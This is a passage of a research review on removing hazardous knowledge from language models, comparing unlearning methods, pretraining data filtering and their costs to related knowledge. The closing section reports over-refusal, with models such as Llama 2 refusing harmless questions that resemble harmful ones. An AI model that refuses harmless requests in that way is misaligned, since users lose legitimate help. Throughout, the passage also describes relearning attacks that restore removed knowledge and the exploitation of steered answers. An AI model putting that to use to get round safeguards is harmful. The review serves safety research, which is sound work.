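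These perfect results are hard to reconcile with the classifier's errors. If the system corrupted 8 of the 108 jurisprudence questions, the model should have lost about four correct answers. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers found a flaw in their first classifiers, which relied on the line naming the subject above each question instead of the question itself. They retrained the classifiers without that line, but some of the reported precision may have come from it, and people don't label their questions by subject when they use a chatbot.

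The error rates also depend on how the classifier is set up. On unrelated benchmarks, the law classifier flagged 0.1% of questions under a simple majority rule and 8.7% with a calibrated cut-off. A WMDP classifier trained on 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and two chemistry questions missed about 27% of the dangerous questions. A developer who has few examples of a topic may have trouble detecting it, even if the topic is isolated from other knowledge.

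*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that checks the model's answer as well as the question. The model first writes a draft. A search tool then looks through a list of facts the developer wants to exclude and finds the entries most similar to the question and draft. If a small added module judges that the draft reveals any of them, it rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user gets the original.

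Kim and colleagues also ran the older methods on Zephyr-7B, including NPO, a relative of gradient ascent. They graded the models' written answers, so a model that wrote nonsense scored zero. The table gives each related subject's score from the run that removed the topic it is related to.

| Method | Law (removed) | Jurisprudence | Econometrics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 62.0 | 43.9 | 34.9 |
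| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 46.3 | 37.7 | 30.0 |
| Embedding-corrupted prompts | 3.0 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 32.2 |
| CURE | 4.8 | 62.0 | 43.9 | 34.9 |

Under RMU, jurisprudence again lost the most, falling 16 points against 6 for econometrics and 5 for mathematics. The choice of method mattered much more than the subject, with the loss in jurisprudence ranging from nothing under CURE to all 62 points under NPO. Embedding-corrupted prompts lowered scores in each related subject by 2 or 3 points, with no sign that jurisprudence was the most affected.

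This only partly supports the rival hypothesis. A filter that never misfires can't reduce performance on related topics, because it leaves the model unchanged. Its success shows that a classifier can tell law questions from econometrics questions, which is much easier than separating the knowledge inside the model. Entanglement can still cause filtering errors when harmless and dangerous requests look alike, but multiple-choice questions from different school subjects rarely do.

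The methods also differ in how much they restrict. Kim and colleagues rewrote TOFU questions to describe authors without naming them, for instance asking about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". On these questions, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7% and embedding-corrupted prompts by 11.2%, compared with 69.2% for CURE. Embedding-corrupted prompts may therefore have a low cost partly because they restrict the model only weakly.

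After CURE removed economics, the model still gave a valid option for 97% of economics questions but was right only 0.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so the system is evidently steering away from correct answers. Anyone who noticed this could rule out the options it chose.

### Editing selected features

CRISP does change the model's parameters, so its results are better evidence of whether the knowledge itself can be separated. It uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network meant to split a model's internal activity into single concepts. Ashuach and colleagues looked for features that were much more active on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. They then trained the model to suppress those features on hazardous texts while keeping its representations of the harmless texts close to the original.

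CRISP lowered Llama-3.1-8B's general biology score by 2.7 points, compared with 9.1 for RMU, even though CRISP also pushed the WMDP biology score lower. On Gemma-2-2B, the losses were 0.8 and 6.5 points, with slightly less forgetting under CRISP. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings of each method, so poor tuning of RMU probably doesn't explain the gap. Most of RMU's damage to general biology was therefore avoidable. In cybersecurity, CRISP had less to improve because RMU did little harm to general computing knowledge.

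Multiple-choice scores may overstate how much ability remains after unlearning. Ashuach and colleagues also had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the fluency of the models' short texts on subjects such as genetics and infection, on a scale from 0 to 2. Llama's rating fell from 1.24 to 0.77 after CRISP removed hazardous biology, and to 0.56 after RMU. A student who asked such a model for an explanation could get a worse one than its biology score suggests.

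Some of the selected features were also less specific than their labels. In Gemma, one feature automatically labelled as being about flowers was also active on texts about viral replication, and another, labelled as being about financial crises, was active on texts about poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have mixed these concepts, or that the labels may be incomplete. CRISP suppresses features only on hazardous texts, which should limit the harm to botany and finance. Its test of general biology leaves out virology, where Li and colleagues found some of the worst damage.

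## Is the cost lower if the topic is left out of training?

Unlearning damages permitted knowledge by changing parameters that this knowledge also uses. With data filtering, the model is trained from random parameters on the remaining text, so there is no step in which removing virology from the model could also damage its knowledge of medicine.

A filtered model can still be worse at medicine, for two reasons. Texts about virology also teach some medicine, such as how the immune system recognises an infected cell, and the model doesn't learn this unless other texts cover it. The filter also deletes some harmless medical texts by mistake.

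Filtering experiments are useful even to a developer who plans to use unlearning. A filtered model corresponds to the retrained model that Dolgova and Stich use as their baseline, so its losses are a rough estimate of the damage that would remain if unlearning worked perfectly.

### How a classifier's mistakes become a near cost

A classifier makes most of its mistakes on texts that resemble the target. The invented numbers below are for a million documents, of which 1% are dangerous.

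| Kind of document | In the training data | Removed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |
| Ordinary biology and medicine | 90,000 | 18,000 | 20% |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 4,500 | 0.5% |

This filter catches 98% of the dangerous documents (its *recall*), but only 30% of the documents it removes are dangerous (its *precision*). It deletes about 3% of the training data, including a fifth of the ordinary biology and medicine. Raising recall further would mean removing documents that look less and less dangerous, and most of the extra deletions would be ordinary biology and medicine.

 

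Texts about an imaginary author are much easier to filter out because the author's name appears in no other context. A search for the name would find nearly every relevant text and almost nothing else. Entanglement can therefore make filtering harder even when the facts are unrelated, because harmless texts look like the target.

### A word list for dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered hazardous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used another model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's forget set, then dropped the terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter, more science-heavy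 final stage.

A milder version removes only the flagged documents that a classifier also labels hazardous. In the final stage, this cut the share removed to 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model for each combination of the two filters, and replaced the removed text so that every model received the same amount. Scores are in percent.

| Main stage | Final stage | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
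|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The first WMDP column excludes questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second column, the researchers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this second test.

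O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering did not harm unrelated abilities, and the average scores support this. Three of the four filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one. The gains come mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They are probably noise, since the unfiltered model scores 47% on LAMBADA in this comparison and 52% elsewhere in the paper.

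MMLU scores fell slightly for every filtered model. The two models filtered with only the word list in the final stage both scored 43.2%, while the two that also used the classifier scored 43.9% and 44.8%. The classifier was added to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged, so the small loss may come from wrongly removing those documents rather than from the absence of hazardous biology. The lost points can't all be in biology. Virology, medical genetics, and high-school and college biology make up about 5% of MMLU's questions, so scores on them would have had to fall by over 30 points to lower the total by 1.7. Some of these differences are likely to be chance, since there was only one model per combination of filters.

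On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. That share was probably higher in the real training data. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, the share of documents removed in the main stage fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. By the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the documents the word list removed were harmless.

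The milder filter removed documents such as a review of infections in Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, a report on lung-transplant rejection and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. A medical student would have some use for all of these. It also removed a page about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering.

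Wasting so much text had little effect on the scores, which suggests that general knowledge is highly redundant. The web has thousands of explanations of the immune system, and a model can miss many of them and still learn how it works. More specialised medical knowledge, found in only a few papers, would be more at risk, and multiple-choice tests at school and college level would hardly detect its loss.

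O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which, like RMU, disrupts a trained model's internal activity on hazardous texts. Both had similarly minor effects on general abilities, so on far cost, at least, leaving the topic out of training had no clear advantage over a good method applied afterwards.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment that filtered text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the studies in which filtering lowered ability on the targeted topic and left other performance largely intact.

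### Removing words instead of documents

Much of the waste comes from deleting whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried deleting individual tokens instead. They targeted medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous topic, and used biology as the adjacent topic. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

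They separated medicine from closely related parts of biology. Medicine includes symptoms and treatments, human physiology, immunology and virology, while non-medical genetics and biochemistry count as biology. To find the medical tokens, they trained a small classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may appear in a sentence about influenza or computer security. They then used the labels in two ways. In *masking*, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

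The largest models with either kind of token filtering scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their MMLU scores fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences or non-scientific subjects. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical knowledge as a *compute slowdown*. They measure how badly a filtered model predicts medical text, then work out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computation the filtered model had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering.

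A 7,000-fold slowdown makes the model's prediction error on medicine far less than 7,000 times as high, because error falls slowly as computation grows. If each tenfold increase in computation lowered the error by 10%, a 7,000-fold difference would make the error about 1.5 times as high. The 7,000-fold figure also probably relies on extending a trend line. Computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size when the amount of training text grows in step with it, so one 7,000th of the computation for a model with 1.8 billion parameters corresponds to a model with about 20 million, well below the smallest in the series.

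### Why single words cost less

The document filter removed the 18% of documents it classed as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so it also removed a similar amount of non-medical text. Medical words are also scattered widely. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so the filter left nearly six in ten documents in the training data with some medical content.

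One web page in Rathi and Radford's sample praises a hydroponic farm for saving water and mentions in passing that it avoids *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, while a token filter can remove only the pathogen names.

To compare token and document filters fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how much each filter removed from the training data, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When the two filters raised the error on medical text equally, the token filter raised the error on biology less. This was true even though the document classifier was more accurate at its own task, scoring 0.94 against the token classifier's 0.89 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Even a more accurate document classifier can't separate useful passages from unwanted ones in the same document.

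This is direct evidence that some of the harm to related knowledge comes from shared texts, the simplest kind of entanglement, and that finer filtering can reduce that harm but can't eliminate it. Biology scores still fell a little with token filtering, and heavier filtering worsened predictions on every kind of text.

Document filtering also made it harder to teach a model to refuse only medical questions, a problem that ordinary test scores would miss. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everyday requests. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more everyday requests. The model with document filtering refused everyday requests almost as often as medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal makes the task easy because the model only has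 to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. They tested a single topic, so the result may not apply to others, but a developer who combines filtering with refusal training should check whether the model also refuses unrelated requests.

### Collecting the topic in parameters that can be deleted

Every filter depends on its labels, and the model learns as much from a document the filter misses as from any other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed SGTM to be less affected by labeling errors. As in the later experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, SGTM steers what the model learns from biology articles into a small reserved part of the network. Shilov and colleagues then delete that part by setting its parameters to zero.

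They compared SGTM with two filters on the English Wikipedia, using models with 254 million parameters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The table gives each model's final prediction error relative to a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth sciences | Culture, geography, history and society |
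|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Strict filter | Higher than with the weak filter | Higher than with the weak filter | Lower |
| SGTM | Highest | Between the two filters | Slightly higher |

The filters improved the models' predictions on distant subjects, making the far cost negative, because the training steps that would have gone to biology went to other articles. SGTM trains on biology and then discards the result, so it had a small positive far cost, which Shilov and colleagues estimate is equivalent to wasting 5–6% of the computation.

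At any given error on medicine and other adjacent subjects, SGTM removed more biology than either filter. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to biology passages inside articles that carry another label. The strict filter deletes such articles entirely and the weak filter keeps them, whereas SGTM seems to move much of their biology to the reserved part of the model even though the passages aren't labelled as biology.

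The researchers tested this idea on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to be removed, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run the model received 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

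However, Spanish and English are easy to separate because they share few words. An article on vaccines uses much the same vocabulary for medicine and virology, so leakage between those topics could be much higher. The Wikipedia results suggest that SGTM still works on such topics, but they don't include a leakage figure.

A single SGTM training run produces two models, one with the reserved part and one without. This is useful for entangled topics because a developer could give the complete version to approved medical researchers, so that only other users would face the near cost.

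### Viral proteins

The clearest measurement of a negligible cost comes from protein language models. Instead of human language, they train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These predictions could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained these models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins to varying degrees.

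The broadest filter removed all viral proteins, plus non-viral proteins with closely related sequences, which together made up 4.8% of the data. In the model with 650 million parameters, this lowered the typical probability of the correct amino acid in a viral protein by about 15%. For non-viral proteins, the probability rose or fell by less than 1% at every model size. A much narrower filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, and had nearly two-thirds of the effect on viral proteins.

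Predictions about mutations followed the same pattern. Maiwald and colleagues scored them by how well the model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on non-viral proteins rose by 0.23, with or without viral proteins in the training data. The score on viral proteins rose by 0.20 when the training data included them and by only 0.07 when they were filtered out. In a third task, predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, filtering slightly improved results on non-viral proteins at three of the five model sizes.

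This is surprising because viral and human proteins consist of the same amino acids and obey the same chemistry. Yet the models evidently learned little about one group from training on the other, and removing some families of viruses had little effect on the rest. A model can therefore learn two closely related topics almost independently.

The result does not separately measure the loss on the few proteins that resemble viral ones, where damage is most likely. The non-viral score is an average over 3,000 proteins of every kind. Damage limited to those few would barely change the average, just as a loss in virology barely changes an MMLU score. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

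In the same study, they trained some of the filtered models further on viral proteins until the missing ability came back. In the 650-million-parameter model, this raised the error on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 units, whereas filtering had changed it by at most 0.008. This training added a topic rather than unlearning one, but the results fit the hypothesis that late, narrow training does more damage than missing data.

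### Why the loss shrinks with distance

In both experiments that measured adjacent topics separately, performance fell most on the target topic, fell less on its neighbours, and held steady or improved on distant subjects. The filtered models didn't go through unlearning, so this pattern must come from the training text rather than from an update that spilled over into shared parameters.

Leaving out the text could still lower the score on the adjacent test in three ways. The filter may have deleted texts on the adjacent topic by mistake, the adjacent test may contain some of the target topic, or the target texts may have taught the model something about the adjacent topic. Better filters and tests would eliminate the first two causes but not the third.

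Mistaken deletions can't explain much of the loss under the weak Wikipedia filter, which kept the articles labelled as medicine, chemistry and earth sciences. But that experiment's tests contain some biology, so part of the loss may be the intended effect. Rathi and Radford avoided this problem by removing medical tokens from their biology texts before measuring the error, though their classifier will have deleted some biology during training. Each experiment rules out one of these two explanations, so it seems likely that learning medicine or biology helps a model slightly with the other.

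With the unlearning method RMU, Zephyr-7B lost most of its introductory virology along with the hazardous kind, and Llama-3.1-8B's general biology score fell by 9 points. If leaving the target text out of training causes only a slight loss in a neighbouring subject, most of these larger losses must come from the unlearning method. The comparison is rough because the models, topics and tests all differ. To settle the question, a developer would have to filter and unlearn the same topic in the same model.

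The pattern is also limited evidence about entanglement, because it shows only that removing one topic does less damage to knowledge further from that topic. The entanglement hypothesis compares the removal of different topics, and predicts that removing medicine does more damage to a model's other knowledge than equally thorough removal of an isolated topic, such as the rules of an obscure board game. None of these experiments filtered an isolated topic for comparison.

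### Does scale ease the problem?

Filtering suppresses the target more strongly in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine. The same was found for viral proteins by Maiwald and colleagues, who also cite a July 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. This happens because, as models grow, unfiltered ones improve at the target faster than filtered ones.

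That is good news about effectiveness, not cost. The evidence on far cost is reassuring, but it mostly shows that there was little cost to reduce. The loss on non-viral proteins was close to zero at 8 million parameters and stayed there at 3 billion.

Filtering could harm adjacent topics more or less as models grow. If larger models learn more from every text, they also learn more medicine from virology papers, and would lose more when those papers are removed. The gap on adjacent topics would then widen for the same reason as the gap on the target. But a larger model also needs fewer examples to learn a subject, so it could learn ordinary biology from whatever the filter left behind. Rathi and Radford found some support for this second possibility. In models of up to 521 million parameters, heavier filtering gave a better balance between losing medicine and keeping other knowledge as the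 models grew, although it still made predictions worse overall.

The same ability to learn from few examples makes the documents a filter misses more dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning (deliberately planting harmful texts in training data) that found the number of texts needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. A developer of a very large model might therefore need a filter that misses almost nothing, and such a filter would delete more ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford likewise warn that filtering could become less effective again at some model size, if a model can learn a dangerous subject from the few samples the filter misses.

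The largest model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and its training was deliberately modest. It scored 45% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. Because it knows so little advanced medicine, it has little of it to lose, so no one has measured how much closely related knowledge a frontier model would lose if virology were filtered out of its training data.

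## Can knowledge of an entangled topic be removed for good?

A filtered model never learned the missing topic, so it has little to recover unless someone teaches it. An unlearned model may still contain the knowledge but fail to produce it when asked directly. A restriction can therefore seem to do little harm to a model's other abilities when it has removed very little. In one test by Shah and colleagues, a model with 13 billion parameters kept about 95% of its general ability after unlearning facts about US senators, but its rate of factual recall about them fell only from 55.5% to 50.6%.

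Two restrictions that perform equally well on direct questions are therefore not equally strong if only one of them lasts. Further training can restore the restricted knowledge, or somebody can deduce it from what the model still knows.

### Do connections protect a fact?

Shah and colleagues took 300 prompts about the Harry Potter books from earlier research, wrote 300 more about senators from 2000 to 2010, and used each in four wordings. They scored every prompt with their graph of connected names, then tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters before and after unlearning by two methods. The first, *Who's Harry Potter*, trains the model to continue target texts with generic alternatives. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other texts.

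Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often. The correlation, r, between connection score and recall was 0.39 to 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. After *Who's Harry Potter* it was still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent it was negative in all eight combinations of subject and model, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the models now tended to recall better-connected facts less often. This reversed relation is weak. The connection score accounts for 15–26% of the variation in recall (r²) before unlearning and at most 6% after gradient ascent.

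Shah and colleagues think that *Who's Harry Potter* hides an answer but leaves the routes by which the model retrieves it, and that a well-connected fact has more of these routes. They think gradient ascent instead repeatedly disturbs the parameters that such a fact shares with others. A simpler explanation is frequency, since names with many links also appear in many texts. Even if the links themselves had no effect, a model would learn facts about these names better at first, and gradient ascent would then train against them more often.

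To test for cause, Shah and colleagues rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject. A sentence about Hermione casting a spell to protect her friends became one that named the spell, the friends, the place and the battle. In the other direction, a list of four named students became "several students". The table shows average factual recall, in percent, before and after the rewriting.

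| Change to the prompt | *Who's Harry Potter* | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| More connected names | 11 → 69 | 13 → 4 |
| Fewer connected names | 74 → 12 | 37 → 62 |

The same rewrites moved recall in opposite directions, so the two methods leave models that respond differently to names. The test is weaker evidence about entanglement, because rewriting a prompt doesn't change how the fact about Hermione is connected to other knowledge inside the model. The longer prompt also supplies facts that a model can repeat, and the graders judged how much of each response was factual, not whether it contained one particular answer. Changing how the models learned the facts, as Wybitul and colleagues did with biology, would be a better test.

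The starting figures are also puzzling because, after gradient ascent, the high-scoring prompts began at 37% and the low-scoring ones at 13%, while a negative correlation would suggest the opposite order.

I think the correlations still show that entanglement can make a fact harder or easier to remove, depending on the method, even if the reason is uncertain. A developer can't assume that the most connected parts of virology will be the hardest to remove, because gradient ascent may remove them first. The model could then give users fabricated answers, which could be worse than giving none. In Shah and colleagues' tests, well-connected prompts were less likely to draw fabricated answers before unlearning but more likely to after gradient ascent.

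### Deleting the facts that imply a fact

A deleted fact may still follow from facts the model has, so removing it for good means deleting some of those too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley, who must be siblings if both are children of Arthur and Molly.

Related facts can reveal an unlearned fact even when they don't prove it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They used a strong language model to judge what somebody could infer from the related facts that a model retained after unlearning. Even facts the model held with low confidence could reveal the unlearned one, and they conclude that the usual tests overestimate how much knowledge unlearning removes.

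Wu and colleagues, who introduced deep unlearning, studied an invented population of 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts. They found that hiding one relationship from anyone who knew their 48 rules of deduction could require deleting more than 10 facts. They then tried four unlearning methods on 55 relationships, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target relationship by itself with little other damage. But when they strengthened each method until it had removed at least 80% of a minimal set of facts whose deletion would hide the relationship, the best result on any model kept only 77% of the other facts.

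The method removed roughly 160 facts to hide one. The logic of the family tree required only a small fraction of those deletions, so most of the damage came from the method's imprecision. Some loss is unavoidable because the facts overlap, but current methods remove far more than that minimum.

The losses were also uneven, with the two Llama models keeping more than 80% of the biographical facts after gradient ascent but only about 60% of the family facts. The models had learned both kinds in the same training run, so this gap can't come from recently learned facts being more fragile, though that might explain the losses among TOFU's imaginary authors. The format of the questions might still explain the gap, since every family question asked how one person was related to another.

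*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) applies the idea to much larger models and to facts they learned in ordinary training. Its method searches the model's knowledge for chains of facts that lead to the target and discards chains that don't support it. It gives more weight to facts the model is more confident of, then looks for a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining chain. For example, if three chains all pass through Ron's parentage, deleting that one fact may be enough.

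The experiment used the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting chains. The results below are for NPO, the relative of gradient ascent, with training on retained facts. The chain score gives full credit for a chain if the unlearned model gets at least one of its facts wrong, and partial credit if the model is only less confident. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about related characters that the model answered as it had before unlearning.

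| Model and forget set | Facts in the set | Chain score | Nearby facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 100 | 56% | 95% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 236 | 88% | 89% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts | 616 | 95% | 61% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 100 | 39% | 93% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, minimum cut | 232 | 58% | 84% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all supporting facts | 639 | 100% | 20% | 74.8% |

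Lasting removal did a lot of damage to knowledge near the target and almost none to distant knowledge. An evaluator who looked only at MMLU would see almost no difference between the three forget sets. Some of the loss near the target may be intended, because a fact near one target can be part of a chain that leads to another. The minimum cut avoids much of the loss, though on Gemma it also leaves many chains usable.

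A larger forget set means more training, which could do damage by itself. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen on 236 examples about the targets alone and compared the result with training on the 236 examples from the minimum cut. With all five methods, the cut broke the chains more thoroughly and lowered the nearby score by a further 3 to 11 points. Because the model and the amount of text were the same, this is a fairly direct estimate of how much more nearby knowledge is lost when the targets are removed more deeply.

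Removing a whole subject would probably mean losing more other knowledge. The average chain score fell from 99% with 50 targets to 73% with 200, partly because the search may have missed more of the chains. Virology contains far more than 200 facts, and ordinary biology supports many of them. A model that reasons better could also deduce more from the remaining facts, so more facts might have to be deleted as models improve.

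### Removing what many texts have in common

Knowledge can also return through training. Researchers test for this by training an unlearned model on some facts from a subject and checking whether it recovers others. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that unlearning is so often reversible because it damages general concepts instead of the target knowledge. In their account, training on almost any related text can repair those concepts, which brings the target knowledge back.

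They illustrate the problem with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can become less likely to produce "Paris" by losing the fact, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the habit of putting an answer after "is". By comparing parameter updates, they estimated that unlearning this sentence would disrupt "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the sentence itself. It would disrupt the original fact 54% as strongly in German and 16% in Russian. The update therefore affected an English sentence pattern more than the fact about France.

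CIR removes the shared part before it changes any parameters. A layer's update is the product of two lists of numbers: the activity entering the layer and the gradient coming back from the error. CIR collects both across the forget set and finds the average of each and the directions in which each varies most. It treats these as general, subtracts them, and computes the update from what remains. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activity and 36 from the gradients.

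An example shows why this helps. Suppose the activity for the French fact is (10, 1, 0) and the activity for the Spanish fact is (10, 0, 1), where the first number represents everything that sentences about capitals share. The cosine between the two lists is 0.99, so an update on one fact strongly affects the other. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of zero.

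Sondej and Yang also report a link between how much unlearning damages a model and how well the forgetting lasts. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded the WMDP score when the model's error on retained texts had risen by 0.1%. Later training usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point, but it never raised the score above the recorded level.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR was stopped when error on general text had risen by 0.1%. The older methods were allowed a 3% rise, because at 0.1% none of them had lowered the WMDP score by more than a point. After retraining, CIR's reduction in the score was 80 times the best older method's in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. A workshop abstract with the same title as the paper gives 30 and 6. Such ratios are unstable when the older method barely lowers the score. If CIR lowers a score by 20 points, the ratio is 20 if the older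 method lowers it by 1 point and 80 if the older method lowers it by a quarter of a point.

Plain scores from other researchers are more informative. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added CIR to two methods and tested them on the same model. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's own training objective, which disrupts the output of the layers thought to store most facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

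| Method | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity after unlearning | The same after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |

RMU did far more damage here than in Li and colleagues' own tests, so its settings may have been poorly chosen. Even so, CIR reduced the MMLU loss from 12.3 points to 1 with about the same amount of forgetting, so most of the damage to knowledge far from the topic was avoidable.

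Durability improved less reliably. RMU with CIR raised error on general text by only 0.6%, though this was above Sondej and Yang's threshold, and the model regained most of what it had forgotten. MLP breaking with CIR kept the rise to 0.1% and lasted better, but 17 points returned. Low damage seems to help a restriction last but doesn't guarantee it.

Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the directions in which representations vary most, and that later training easily reverses those changes. They designed a method that targets the less prominent directions. Combined with MLP breaking and CIR, it held the cybersecurity score to 31.6% after retraining, with MMLU at 64.7%.

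### Does lasting removal have to cost more?

The results on CIR suggest that careful unlearning does less damage to a model's other knowledge and is more durable, while those on deep unlearning suggest that more durable removal does more damage. The two sets of results concern different ways for knowledge to come back. CIR makes it harder to restore the deleted facts by training, but does not remove other facts that imply them. It also assumes that whatever the forget texts have in common is harmless, which suits isolated facts better than a subject whose general principles are dangerous. MMLU and general text mostly measure damage to distantly related knowledge, so CIR's effect on a neighbouring subject such as medicine remains unclear.

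Existing methods rarely remove a topic thoroughly and durably while preserving a model's other abilities. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six methods on three language models and found a trade-off among forgetting, durability and reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image generators. The method whose target reappeared least often, in 0.5% of pictures from indirect prompts, scored 59 for preserving similar concepts. Another scored 85, but the target reappeared in 24.5% of such pictures.

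Data filtering avoids part of this trade-off. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning for longer than models with safeguards added after training, and they lost little general ability. But they could still use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it. A model that understands ordinary biology can apply it to a new text about either a vaccine or a dangerous virus. Removing that skill would also remove much of what makes the model useful to a medical student.

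## Why do models refuse harmless questions near a restricted topic?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a medical student would lose nothing if the model refused only dangerous requests. But models also refuse harmless ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it more likely to refuse any request that shares features with them, even harmless ones. Suppose "kill" appears in 100 training requests, all of them harmful. A model that refuses every request containing "kill" gets all 100 right, so training on them doesn't teach it to use the rest of the request. If the developer adds 50 harmless requests that contain "kill", each with a helpful answer, the same rule gets a third of the examples wrong.

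### XSTest and OR-Bench

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. They also wrote 200 harmful counterparts by changing a few words, for example replacing "a Python process" with "a person". The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that two models of the time refused. Llama 2 used its original system prompt, a standing instruction to be safe.

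| Type of question | Example | Llama 2, full refusal | Llama 2, partial refusal | GPT-4, full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word with two meanings | Buying a can of coke | 28 | 24 | 0 |
| Figure of speech | Making someone explode with laughter | 12 | 68 | 0 |
| Harmless target | Gutting a fish | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Harmless setting | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Definition | What LSD is | 40 | 16 | 4 |
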